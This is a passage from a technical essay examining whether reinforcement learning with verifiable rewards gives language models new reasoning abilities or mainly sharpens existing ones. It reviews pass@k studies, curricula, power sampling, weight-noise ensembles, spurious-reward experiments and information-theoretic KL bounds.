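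Even after long training, the model often made no meaningful progress in harder categories, including games, programming puzzles and visual patterns, where it most needed new steps. The team attributed this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggested further fine-tuning data to give the model a start.

### Twenty correct steps in a row

Even when formatting isn't the problem, a model can go from certain failure to regular success without learning any new kind of step. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the task is

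$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$$

so nobody will ever see it succeed. Now suppose that training raises each step to 95%. The chance becomes

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

and with 16 attempts the trained model succeeds 99.9% of the time. This matches the pattern that the ProRL team reported, with the base at zero for every budget and the trained model at 100%, yet the base was already taking every one of the steps one time in ten. The change is large when added up over the answer (about 40 nats of KL), but it consists entirely of making known steps more reliable.

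A model could not learn this skill through reinforcement learning on the 20-step task alone, since no attempt would ever earn a reward, but it could learn from shorter versions. The model solves a two-step version 1% of the time, so a group of 16 answers includes a correct one about 15% of the time. Partial credit also helps, and ProRL used it in its rewards for puzzles and code.

A researcher could test this explanation by giving the base model part of a correct solution and measuring how often it gets the next step right. A rate of 10% at every step would mean that training only improved reliability, while a rate near zero at one step would be much better evidence that training added a new ability. Pass@k can't distinguish these cases because it only measures whether the whole chain succeeds.

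### Thousands of attempts for the base model

The ProRL result also looks weaker when the base model gets more attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shares four of its seven authors with ProRL. It retested the ProRL models and several others with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and 16,384 per Reasoning Gym puzzle, then sorted the problems by which model, base or trained, solved them at least once. The counts below cover mathematics, science, factual questions, code and puzzles.

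| Trained model | Both solved | Only the base | Only the trained model | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 163 | 36 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. The first version of ProRL lost 163 and gained 36, or 1.5% of the problems it could solve. Of the 36 it gained, 31 were outside mathematics. Wu and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly keeps a model within the range of solutions its base could already reach.

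Training expanded coverage on a few Reasoning Gym tasks, namely Boxnet, Dice and Arc 1D. On others, such as graph colouring and making palindromes, both the base and trained models approached perfect scores with enough attempts, but the trained model needed fewer. Training reduced coverage on a third group, which included counting animals' legs and working out family relationships.

The mathematics counts should be read with caution. On the 2024 AIME, the base solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3%) within 8,192 attempts, and ProRL solved 25 (83.3%). But with that many attempts, even random guessing would hit any given answer 99.97% of the time, so the comparison mostly measures how widely each model spreads its answers. The counts can also hide gains, because a problem counts as solved by both models even if the base reached the answer by luck and the trained model solved it properly.

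Even with a large sampling budget, a base model can fail at a long chain of steps it knows how to do. If it gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it would still fail all 16,384 attempts about 98% of the time. The trained model could therefore have solved the few puzzles that the base model didn't by becoming more reliable at known steps. The counts show which solutions became reachable in practice, but not how far the model had to move to reach them.

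### Problems that the model always fails

Since GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong, a model can improve on such a problem only through training on others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write down how this spillover works. When the model trains on answer $y$ to problem $x$, its log-probability for answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

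$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ the advantage. If the two gradients point in similar directions, reinforcing one correct solution makes the other more likely. If they point in opposite directions, it makes the other less likely. Training on easy problems could in principle unlock hard ones this way, and it could equally bury them.

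Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on about 40,000 competition problems, and kept a fixed set of answers that the base model had written before training. The probability the trained models gave to the base's correct answers kept falling during training, and average pass@256 fell below the base's after about 300 steps. The drop in log-probability on those correct answers is close to a KL divergence. If it were averaged over all of the base's answers, right and wrong, it would be exactly KL(base ‖ trained). So the spillover here was mostly harmful, and coverage fell as distance from the base grew.

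One remedy for falling pass@k at large sample budgets was to train only on problems the model rarely solves, with a penalty on KL(base‖trained), which heavily penalizes dropping a rare solution. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@k at large budgets rose throughout training. The method makes rare solutions more common, but the model must already succeed at least occasionally.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses a teacher model to help with problems that the model being trained never solves. Each of the method's three rounds begins with the model making 256 attempts at every training problem. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first correct answer, then pick ten that take more than 32 attempts and ten that lie just beyond 256. They fine-tune the model on the teacher's worked solutions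 to these 20 problems. Ordinary GRPO then trains the model on problems of varying difficulty, leaving out the easiest once the model no longer needs them. Because each round repeats the 256-attempt test, the chosen problems get harder as the model improves.

They compared the result with the base model and with ordinary RLVR on two years of the AIME and on MATH500. Averaged over all five starting models and the three tests, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base under the curriculum, and fell 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR. The MATH500 scores, which rest on 500 problems and not 30, look like this:

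| Starting model | Base, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | Ordinary RLVR, pass@1 | Ordinary RLVR, pass@256 | Curriculum, pass@1 | Curriculum, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.8 | 95.4 | 66.4 | 95.6 | 67.0 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 94.1 | 24.0 | 92.4 | 63.9 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3 | 91.7 | 46.2 | 96.4 | 34.4 | 94.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.2 | 73.6 | 12.4 | 55.4 | 15.4 | 88.0 |
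| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 78.2 | 13.4 | 84.2 | 26.2 | 85.6 |

The curriculum raised pass@256 for every model, although ordinary RLVR did better on Qwen3-8B. The Llama model changed the most. Before the curriculum, it had failed 170 problems across the three tests, with 256 attempts at each. Afterward it solved 90 of these but failed about 21 that it had solved before.

Across all five models, the researchers count 538 problems that the base models never solved, 226 of which became solvable after training. Some of these counts seem inconsistent with the scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they report 86 unsolved problems, but its pass@256 scores imply about 53. The base models' single-attempt scores are also strangely low. The last model in the table, which DeepSeek distilled from R1, scores 15.2% on MATH500, far below what such a model should score. A tight length limit or a strict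 rule for extracting answers could explain this, in which case part of the improvement would come from learning to finish within the limit and in the right format.

If the gains are real, they didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. The model learned the new material by imitating the teacher's solutions, and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same solutions without the later GRPO. The experiment shows that a few dozen demonstrations combined with RLVR can extend what a model solves, but it provides little evidence on whether RLVR alone can find missing steps.

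### A puzzle in an invented language

A cleaner test uses a task that can't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built one from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players lay out a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They rewrote the game as a small programming language with two main kinds of component, one that reads the tape and one that adds to it, and generated new puzzles. In the family they studied most closely, called HAS, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given colour pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. There were 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing.

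The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion weights. It solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, or 12,800 attempts in total, so its average success rate was probably below 0.02%.

GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress, as expected with zero advantages. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the fraction of test tapes it handled correctly. The partial scores improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. After that, the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

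Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, meaning sudden improvement after a long plateau, and interpret it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. The shape of the curve alone is weak evidence for that. The model learns only from successes, so the number of useful updates per step is proportional to the success rate $p$. If each useful update also raises $p$ by a fixed proportion, $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^2$, and $1/p$ falls at a constant rate. Going from 0.01% to 1% takes $1/p$ from 10,000 to 100, which is 99% of the way to zero. Nearly all the run would therefore look like a plateau even without a sudden discovery at the end. Real optimizers rescale small gradients, which would shorten the plateau, but the pattern would be similar.

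The result is still the strongest sign of new ability among these experiments. The language was new, the test puzzles weren't in the training set, and the perfect score suggests that the model learned a general procedure for the whole family. The model probably drew on earlier knowledge to learn this procedure, since tracking how much of a pattern has appeared so far is a standard idea in computer science that the model may have known in other languages.

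Much of the change could also be an increase in reliability. If a correct program takes 15 choices and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, it would succeed about once in 33,000 attempts and have about a two-in-three chance of failing all 12,800 test attempts. Partial credit would then have improved the individual choices until whole programs began to work.

Pass rates give a lower bound on how far training moved a model from its base. If the base solves a problem at most 0.02% of the time and the trained model always solves it, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained} \,\|\, \text{base})$ is at least $\ln(1/0.0002)$, or about 8.5 nats per answer, and could be much larger.

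The same researchers also tested how far learned skills carry over, using programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon. In one test, the model trained separately on rotating containers and on rotating objects, then had to handle both at once. In another, special starting conditions made the motion repeat exactly, so the usual approach no longer fit. On this benchmark, training carried over well to harder versions of the same problem and to combinations of trained skills, though less well as complexity rose. It carried over poorly to problems that needed an unfamiliar kind of solution.

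### Combining skills the model already has

Combinations of skills are easier to study when the researcher controls which skills the model already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled this by using functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if $g$ doubles every letter and $f$ reverses the string, $f(g(\text{abc}))$ is ccbbaa. They first taught the model the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for predicting the result of applying several in a row.

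In this design, accuracy on the single functions gives a baseline for accuracy on the combination. A model that computes each function correctly 90% of the time should get two in a row right about 81% of the time, if it can pass the first result to the second. If it scores far below that, it has trouble combining the functions, and better reliability on the single functions can't fully explain a later gain.

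Yuan and colleagues report that the model learned combinations it had not seen, handled longer chains than those in training, and transferred the ability to a different task. Ordinary next-token training on the same kind of data did not produce these results. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by composing old ones.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics problems. It joins two problems so that the answer to the first becomes a quantity in the second, and trains on the joined problem. Models trained this way did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems. The reward is still based only on the final answer, but a model that gets the first problem wrong will seldom get the final answer right, so the reward indirectly depends on an intermediate step. Joined problems should therefore reward lucky guesses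 less often. Because the paper compares two ways of training, it is weaker evidence than the string task that the base model couldn't combine the parts beforehand.

*Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on arithmetic in finite fields, where numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum. The training covered two kinds of sub-problem, evaluating an expression and inverting one. One training mix also included some problems that chained two sub-problems, and the other had none. Both models then went through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. Only the model that had already seen two-part chains improved, although the other had all the individual skills. The paper notes that this result is in tension with the string experiment.

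The missing reward signal may explain some of the conflict. If a model that has never chained sub-problems solves a three-part chain once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers contain a success, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. Starting with two-part chains, or rewarding each correct part, might have produced a different result. The models may also have learned different things in pretraining. Ordinary text and code are full of operations applied one after another, so a language model may need only a little training to do the same with strings, while passing results along in an unfamiliar arithmetic may be less like anything it saw in pretraining.

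Learning to combine skills might not move a model far from its base. If the base lacks only the decision to carry the first result into the second part, training would change a few tokens in each answer, and the rest could stay almost as the base would have written it. Confirming this would take a token-by-token comparison of the model before and after training, like the one that located the changed positions in the AIME answers, because accuracy on longer chains doesn't measure how many tokens changed.

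## Getting the gains without reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, other ways of making it more reliable should also raise its scores. Researchers have tried careful sampling from the base model, random changes to its weights, training that adjusts only a few parameters, and training with random rewards. On small open models, several of these methods match or approach GRPO's scores, though careful sampling and random weight changes need far more computation per answer.

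### Sampling the answers the base model finds likely

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the weights alone and changed only how they drew answers. Solutions from models trained with reinforcement learning tend to be ones that the base model already finds likely, as Yue and colleagues had seen. Karan and Du therefore sampled from a sharpened version of the base model, which they call the power distribution:

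$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

Here $y$ is a whole answer. When $\alpha$ is 4, the value that worked best, an answer twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time and ignores what follows, whereas the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The base model gives the first opening 40%, and it leads to a single solution. The second gets 60% and leads to two solutions of 30% each. Sharpening only the opening with an exponent of 4 leaves the first with about 16%, because $0.4^4$ is much smaller than $0.6^4$. Sharpening whole answers gives it 61%, because $0.4^4$ is larger than $2\times0.3^4$. The power distribution therefore favours openings whose probability is concentrated in one solution.

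Sampling from the power distribution exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities and never checks whether an answer is right. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The algorithm keeps the new version if it is more probable under the power distribution, after a correction for how likely the model is to write each version, and otherwise keeps it only some of the time. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

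For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO on the training split of MATH, a set of competition math problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one attempt. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and the GPQA subset they used has 198 hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
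| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

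On MATH500, the test closest to GRPO's training data, power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain over the base model for the first Qwen model and 86% for the second. Lowering the temperature alone recovered more than half of the gain, 67% for the first model and 54% for the second.

The Phi results are weaker evidence. GRPO barely improved that model on MATH500 and made it worse at programming, so GRPO was easy for power sampling to beat. The two Qwen models also have identical base scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error.

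Power sampling also avoided the loss of rare solutions. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every $k$ greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large $k$.

Even with the weights unchanged, the outputs can move well away from the base. At a token where the base is split 60 to 40, an exponent of 4 changes the split to about 84 to 16, a KL divergence of 0.13 nats. An answer with 70 such choices would be about 9 nats from the base.

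Because of the rewriting, the sampler generates about $NT/4B$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $B$ is the block size and $N$ is the number of rewriting attempts per block. The average MATH500 answer had 679 tokens, which makes the multiplier 8.84. Karan and Du note that this is roughly as much generation as one pass of GRPO over a dataset of the same size. But training happens once, while the sampler needs the extra computation for every question. The multiplier also grows with the length of the answer. With the same settings, a 10,000-token answer would take about 130 times the usual computation. Later work tries to reduce the computation. For example, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

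### Random changes to the weights

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) changes a model's weights without computing a gradient. Its procedure, RandOpt, makes 5,000 copies of a model and adds random noise to every weight in each copy. It scores each copy on 200 training problems and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. Gan and Isola gave GRPO and the other baselines the same amount of training computation.

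One paper concludes that a large model's pretrained weights are surrounded by so many variants specialized in particular tasks that random guessing finds them. When random noise was added to copies of Qwen2.5 models, the share that did at least as well as the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. Copies that improved on one task tended to get worse at others.

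RandOpt's copies are "near" the base model only in a loose sense, since they are at least five times as far from it, weight for weight, as the GRPO model. RandOpt's noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.003 per weight. GRPO ran for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, so it could move most weights by no more than about 0.0002.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found that the gains don't depend on the neighbourhood of the weights. Adding noise to a single layer block recovered much of the improvement. They then froze the model and gave each copy a random bias, one number for every token in the vocabulary. Each copy adds its bias to the model's output scores at every step, so one copy might slightly favour "therefore" and another might avoid it. Selection and voting stayed the same.

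They also tried voting with no selection, drawing 50 ordinary samples from the base at a temperature of 0.7. The table compares the original results with the replication for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. GRPO gives one answer per question, and the voting methods use 50.

| Test | Experiment | Base | Voting on ordinary samples | Noise on weights | Noise on output scores | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
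| Countdown | Original | 64.8 | 66.8 | 85.0 | – | 68.5 |
| | Replication | 66.6 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 | – |
| GSM8K | Original | 82.9 | 81.4 | 89.5 | – | 87.0 |
| | Replication | 87.5 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.9 | – |
| MATH-500 | Original | 60.6 | 61.5 | 73.7 | – | 63.5 |
| | Replication | 63.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 | – |

The two teams disagree most about ordinary voting. On Countdown, Gan and Isola found that it added 2 points, while Dufour and colleagues found that it added more than 25. If the replication is right, most of RandOpt's gain on this model comes from asking the model 50 times and taking the most common answer. Selection matters more for weaker models. With a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown, ordinary voting reached at most 34.3%, while noisy weights reached 37.4%.

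Much of the advantage over GRPO in the original experiment also comes from voting over 50 answers while the GRPO model gives only one. When Gan and Isola applied voting to the GRPO model as well, its Countdown accuracy rose to about 79%.

Even so, when voting solves a problem, the base model already gives the right answer more often than any wrong one, which pass@k does not show. One lucky guess among 256 attempts counts toward pass@256 but will almost never win a vote. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a vote over 50 attempts picks the right one nearly every time, although a single attempt fails 60% of the time.

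Part of the gain is more superficial, because it comes from correcting the format of answers. Gan and Isola found that when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on GSM8K, 19.0 points came from problems the base had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Format corrections also made up a large share of GRPO's gain.

RandOpt needs 50 full answers for each question. Gan and Isola removed this requirement by fine-tuning the base model on answers that the 50 copies had written to 500 training problems. The resulting single model scored 74.9% on GSM8K with 1.5 billion weights and 84.3% with 3 billion, compared with 72.1% and 83.2% for GRPO.

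### Training a handful of numbers

Both of those methods leave open how small a permanent change to the model could be. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank update to each matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the smallest such update is one column times one row, which has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Going lower means fixing the column and row in advance and training only how strongly to apply them.

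*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) shows, according to Gan and Isola's summary, that a model can learn mathematical reasoning tasks when training updates only 13 parameters. The trained model needs no voting or resampling, so its answers take about as much compute to generate as base-model answers of the same length.

Thirteen numbers can still change the outputs a great deal, because each one can act on the whole network. Temperature is a single number, and dividing it by four has the same effect as multiplying the output layer by four, so a training run could learn this change with that multiplier as its only parameter. In Karan and Du's experiments, low temperature raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 49.6% to 69.0%. Because 13 numbers can store very little, a higher score after such a small update is good evidence that the base already had the knowledge the test needed.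 The outputs may still have moved far from the base.

### Supplying only the timing

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), co-written by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, tests the idea that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform. On a hard problem, these steps include continuing with the current approach, checking a result, and going back to try another method. The base model was trained on human writing that contains all of these steps, but it may choose badly between them.

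The researchers tried to reproduce the trained model's behaviour by making a small set of additions to the base model, an approach they call constructive model diffing. They used a set of vectors, each representing one category of reasoning step inside the base model, and used the trained model to select which category should come next. The base model wrote the solution, and at chosen points the researchers applied the vector for the selected category. They intervened on only about 5% to 12% of tokens.

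They then measured how much of the performance gap the combination closed. For models trained with reinforcement learning, it closed roughly 76% on average. For example, if a base model scored 40% and the trained one 60%, the combination would score about 55%. It closed far less of the gap for models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, and a meaningful share only when the base model was larger. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to coordinate mechanisms it already has, while imitating another model's reasoning adds new ones.

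This agrees with the token-swapping experiments and has the same weakness, since the trained model must run alongside the base model and supply the decisions. Making those decisions may take skill. If the trained model signals "go back" exactly when the last line contains an error, the base model performs a step it can already do, but the trained model has found the error. A stricter test would take the signal from something that can't solve the problem, such as a much smaller model.

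The remaining 24% is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from abilities the base lacks or from the crudeness of a fixed set of categories. The same two explanations could account for the poor recovery for the fine-tuned models, though the better results with larger bases suggest that a small base lacks some of what R1's reasoning requires.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards unrelated to whether the answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of how errors in the reward affect RLVR, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

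Random rewards push every answer up as often as down, but they can still change a model because clipping limits the downward pushes on likely tokens and not the upward ones. With the usual limit of 20%, training stops pushing down a token that started at 90% once it falls below 72%. The upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops the upward pushes. Over many batches, the model should drift toward whatever it already favoured. Shao and colleagues propose that in Qwen2.5-Math this was a habit of reasoning in the form of computer code, which works well on these math problems.

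*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that clipped training on random rewards mostly changes how spread out the model's choices are, which would make its effect roughly the same as lowering the temperature. The gains are similar in size: low temperature gave the same model 19.4 points on the same test, though the two evaluations may have used different sampling settings.

Another explanation is that the model had memorized the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training on meaningless rewards switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. This would explain why the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and why Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. On a benchmark without such contamination,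 only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Memorization would also affect the sampling results, because a model gives memorized solutions a high probability and power sampling favors high-probability text. The Qwen models' MATH500 scores may therefore partly reflect recall, and the tests the models had not seen in training would be a better guide.

*Checking the Checkers* challenges both explanations by citing a study which found that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family if the models are strong enough. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the second point with a control experiment. Its training prompts had an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. Coin tosses decided the rewards. After 500 steps, an OLMo-2 model's accuracy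 on real problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction produced a sharply different result.

The training problems and rewards contained no mathematics, so the ability to solve the extra 48% must have come from pretraining. This also rules out contaminated reinforcement learning data as the cause, though the test itself might have appeared in the pretraining data. The prompt asked for the final answer on a line in a particular format, and the model may mostly have learned to write out its reasoning and follow that format. For this model, then, a large gain from reinforcement learning doesn't have to involve learning about the task.

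### Equal scores and equal abilities

A method that matches GRPO's average score may not solve the same problems. If two models each score 75% on a test, they might solve the same problems, or they might have only 50% of the problems in common and each solve a different 25%. The comparisons above report averages, so they can't rule out such differences.

A score can also rise with no gain in ability. One test in *Neural Thickets* has models sort chemical reactions into ten classes. Adding noise to the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and selecting among the noisy copies raised its score to 24.9%, while ordinary voting reached at most 6.9%. But Dufour and colleagues found that the model named the most common class for 76% of the reactions, and naming that class every time would have scored 31.9%.

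How large a gain looks depends on the baseline as much as on the method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, notes that worked examples in the prompt can change a base model's mathematics score substantially, and that longer examples generally help. Base models also make frequent formatting errors. A low base score makes any method look more effective. A weak GRPO run also makes the alternatives look competitive. Gan and Isola's GRPO run added only 2.9 points to OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500. Yue and colleagues' GRPO runs more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same kind of problems, though that model had more room to improve.

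Most of these tests also use problems that the base can already solve fairly often, where sharpening and voting should work. One exception is the smallest model in Gan and Isola's comparison with GRPO, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights. It solved 0.1% of Countdown problems on a single attempt and 5.9% at least once in 50 attempts. GRPO raised its single-attempt accuracy to 13.0%. RandOpt reached 8.4% with 50 votes, and ordinary voting reached only 0.3%. This is one model on one task, but the ranking is what one would expect if the alternatives depend on an answer the base already favours. None of these methods has been tested on a task like the invented factory language, where the base failed all 12,800 attempts.

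Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare, as Gan and Isola acknowledge. It wouldn't work for writing a story, because 50 copies of a model would write different ones. Power sampling can handle any text, and it beat GRPO with all three models on a benchmark of general helpfulness. But it rewrites what the model has already written, which is a problem when the model works by running commands, because some commands can't be undone.

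Power sampling also becomes much less practical on long tasks. If an agent writes 500,000 tokens while fixing a piece of software, power sampling at the published settings would generate about 6,500 times as many. Models that do such work need the reliability trained into their weights, so that each answer takes no more compute than usual, and so far developers have done this mainly with reinforcement learning.

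## What information theory allows

Any method that makes a model answer correctly more often, whether sampling, voting, random noise or reinforcement learning, must shift the model's outputs by some minimum amount. A short formula gives that minimum using only the model's success rates before and after. A separate calculation measures the information in a reward of 1 or 0, and the amount is so low that some researchers doubt how much reinforcement learning can teach.

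### The smallest shift that a gain requires

Suppose the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$ and the trained model with probability $q$. Now replace each possible answer with its mark, right or wrong, so that only two outcomes remain. Discarding detail can't make two distributions easier to tell apart (this is the data-processing inequality), so the divergence between the marks is never larger than the divergence between the answers:

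$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, work out which policy reaches this minimum. They split the divergence of any policy with success rate $q$ into the right-hand side above plus

$$q\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{+}\|\,\pi_0^{+})+(1-q)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{-}\|\,\pi_0^{-})$$

where $+$ marks the distribution over correct answers alone and $-$ the distribution over wrong ones. These extra terms vanish only if the correct answers keep their relative probabilities, and the wrong ones keep theirs. The cheapest way to improve is therefore to multiply the probability of every correct answer by $q/p$ and that of every wrong answer by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The filtered distribution discussed earlier is the case where $q$ is 1, at a cost of $-\ln p$.

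The smallest change that raises a model's success rate from 10% to 90% makes each correct answer nine times as likely and each wrong one a ninth as likely. The resulting KL divergence from the base model is $0.9\ln 9-0.1\ln 9$, or 1.76 nats. The table also gives the minimum for lower starting success rates, in both orders of the divergence.

| Success before | Success after | Minimum, trained model first | Minimum, base model first |
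| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 1.8 nats | 1.8 nats |
| 1% | 90% | 3.8 nats | 2.2 nats |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5.9 nats | 2.3 nats |
| 0.0001% | 90% | 12.1 nats | 2.3 nats |

With the trained model first in the divergence, each tenfold drop in the starting rate adds about 2 nats. More generally, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) state in *Mining or Synthesis?* that the minimum grows like $q\ln N$ for a problem that a model solves once in $N$ attempts. A model can therefore go from almost never solving a problem to usually solving it with a divergence of a few nats, much less than the 30 nats in the worked example where one token in 50 changed.

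When the base model comes first in the KL divergence, as in the forgetting law, the minimum divergence depends mainly on how rare failures become and hardly at all on how rare successes were. Reducing the failure rate to 10% requires at most 2.3 nats, and reducing it to one in 1,000 requires at most 6.9. Wang and colleagues prove that the same reweighted policy achieves the minimum in this order too.

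### How far training goes past the minimum

The formula gives the minimum distance a model must move to achieve a gain, but training may move it much further. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a KL term the objective contains only the expected reward. All always-correct policies then score the same, however far they are from the base model. These include the one nearest the base and one that writes the same memorized solution every time. If the base gives that solution a probability of $e^{-300}$, the memorizing policy is 300 nats from the base.

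A KL term removes this indifference because it makes the best policy a reweighting of the base model's answers. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the best policy still has this form when the objective rewards pass@k instead of average accuracy. Only the strength of the reweighting changes, and it varies across prompts with the model's success rate.

In the GRPO runs of Chen and colleagues, the 1-billion-weight Llama model ended 70.6 nats from its base on Countdown, measured with the base first. Even if training had cut its failures to one in 1,000 on every problem, that improvement would have required at most 6.9 nats. The other 64 or so probably came from changes in length, layout and wording, and from a preference for some correct solutions over others.

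Sampling from the current model doesn't guarantee a small move from the base either. Wang and colleagues studied self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the model writes its own answers and then learns, token by token, to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra material such as a worked solution. They prove that the distance beyond the minimum equals the expected divergence between the informed copy's predictions and those of the minimum-distance policy, summed over the answer's tokens. A copy that favours one layout or line of reasoning adds distance even when other continuations are just as likely to succeed.

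In these experiments, SDPO learned faster than GRPO but retained less of what it learned. Training on mathematics raised AIME accuracy from 32.7% to 56.4% with SDPO and to 44.7% with GRPO. The team then trained the same models on science, tool use and programming in turn. By the end, the SDPO model had fallen to 34.4% on mathematics and to 9.9% on tool use, where the starting model scored 48.9%. The GRPO model finished above its starting point in every category. SDPO used a learning rate ten times higher, which by itself would cause more drift, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

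### The cost of a chain of steps

The chain of 20 steps from the discussion of new abilities costs more. Raising one step from 10% to 95% takes at least

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.10}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.90}\approx 1.99\ \text{nats}$$

and by the chain rule 20 such steps take about 40 nats, provided the model always goes on to the next step. If an attempt ends at the first wrong step, the trained model gets through only 12.8 steps on average, and the total is about 26 nats.

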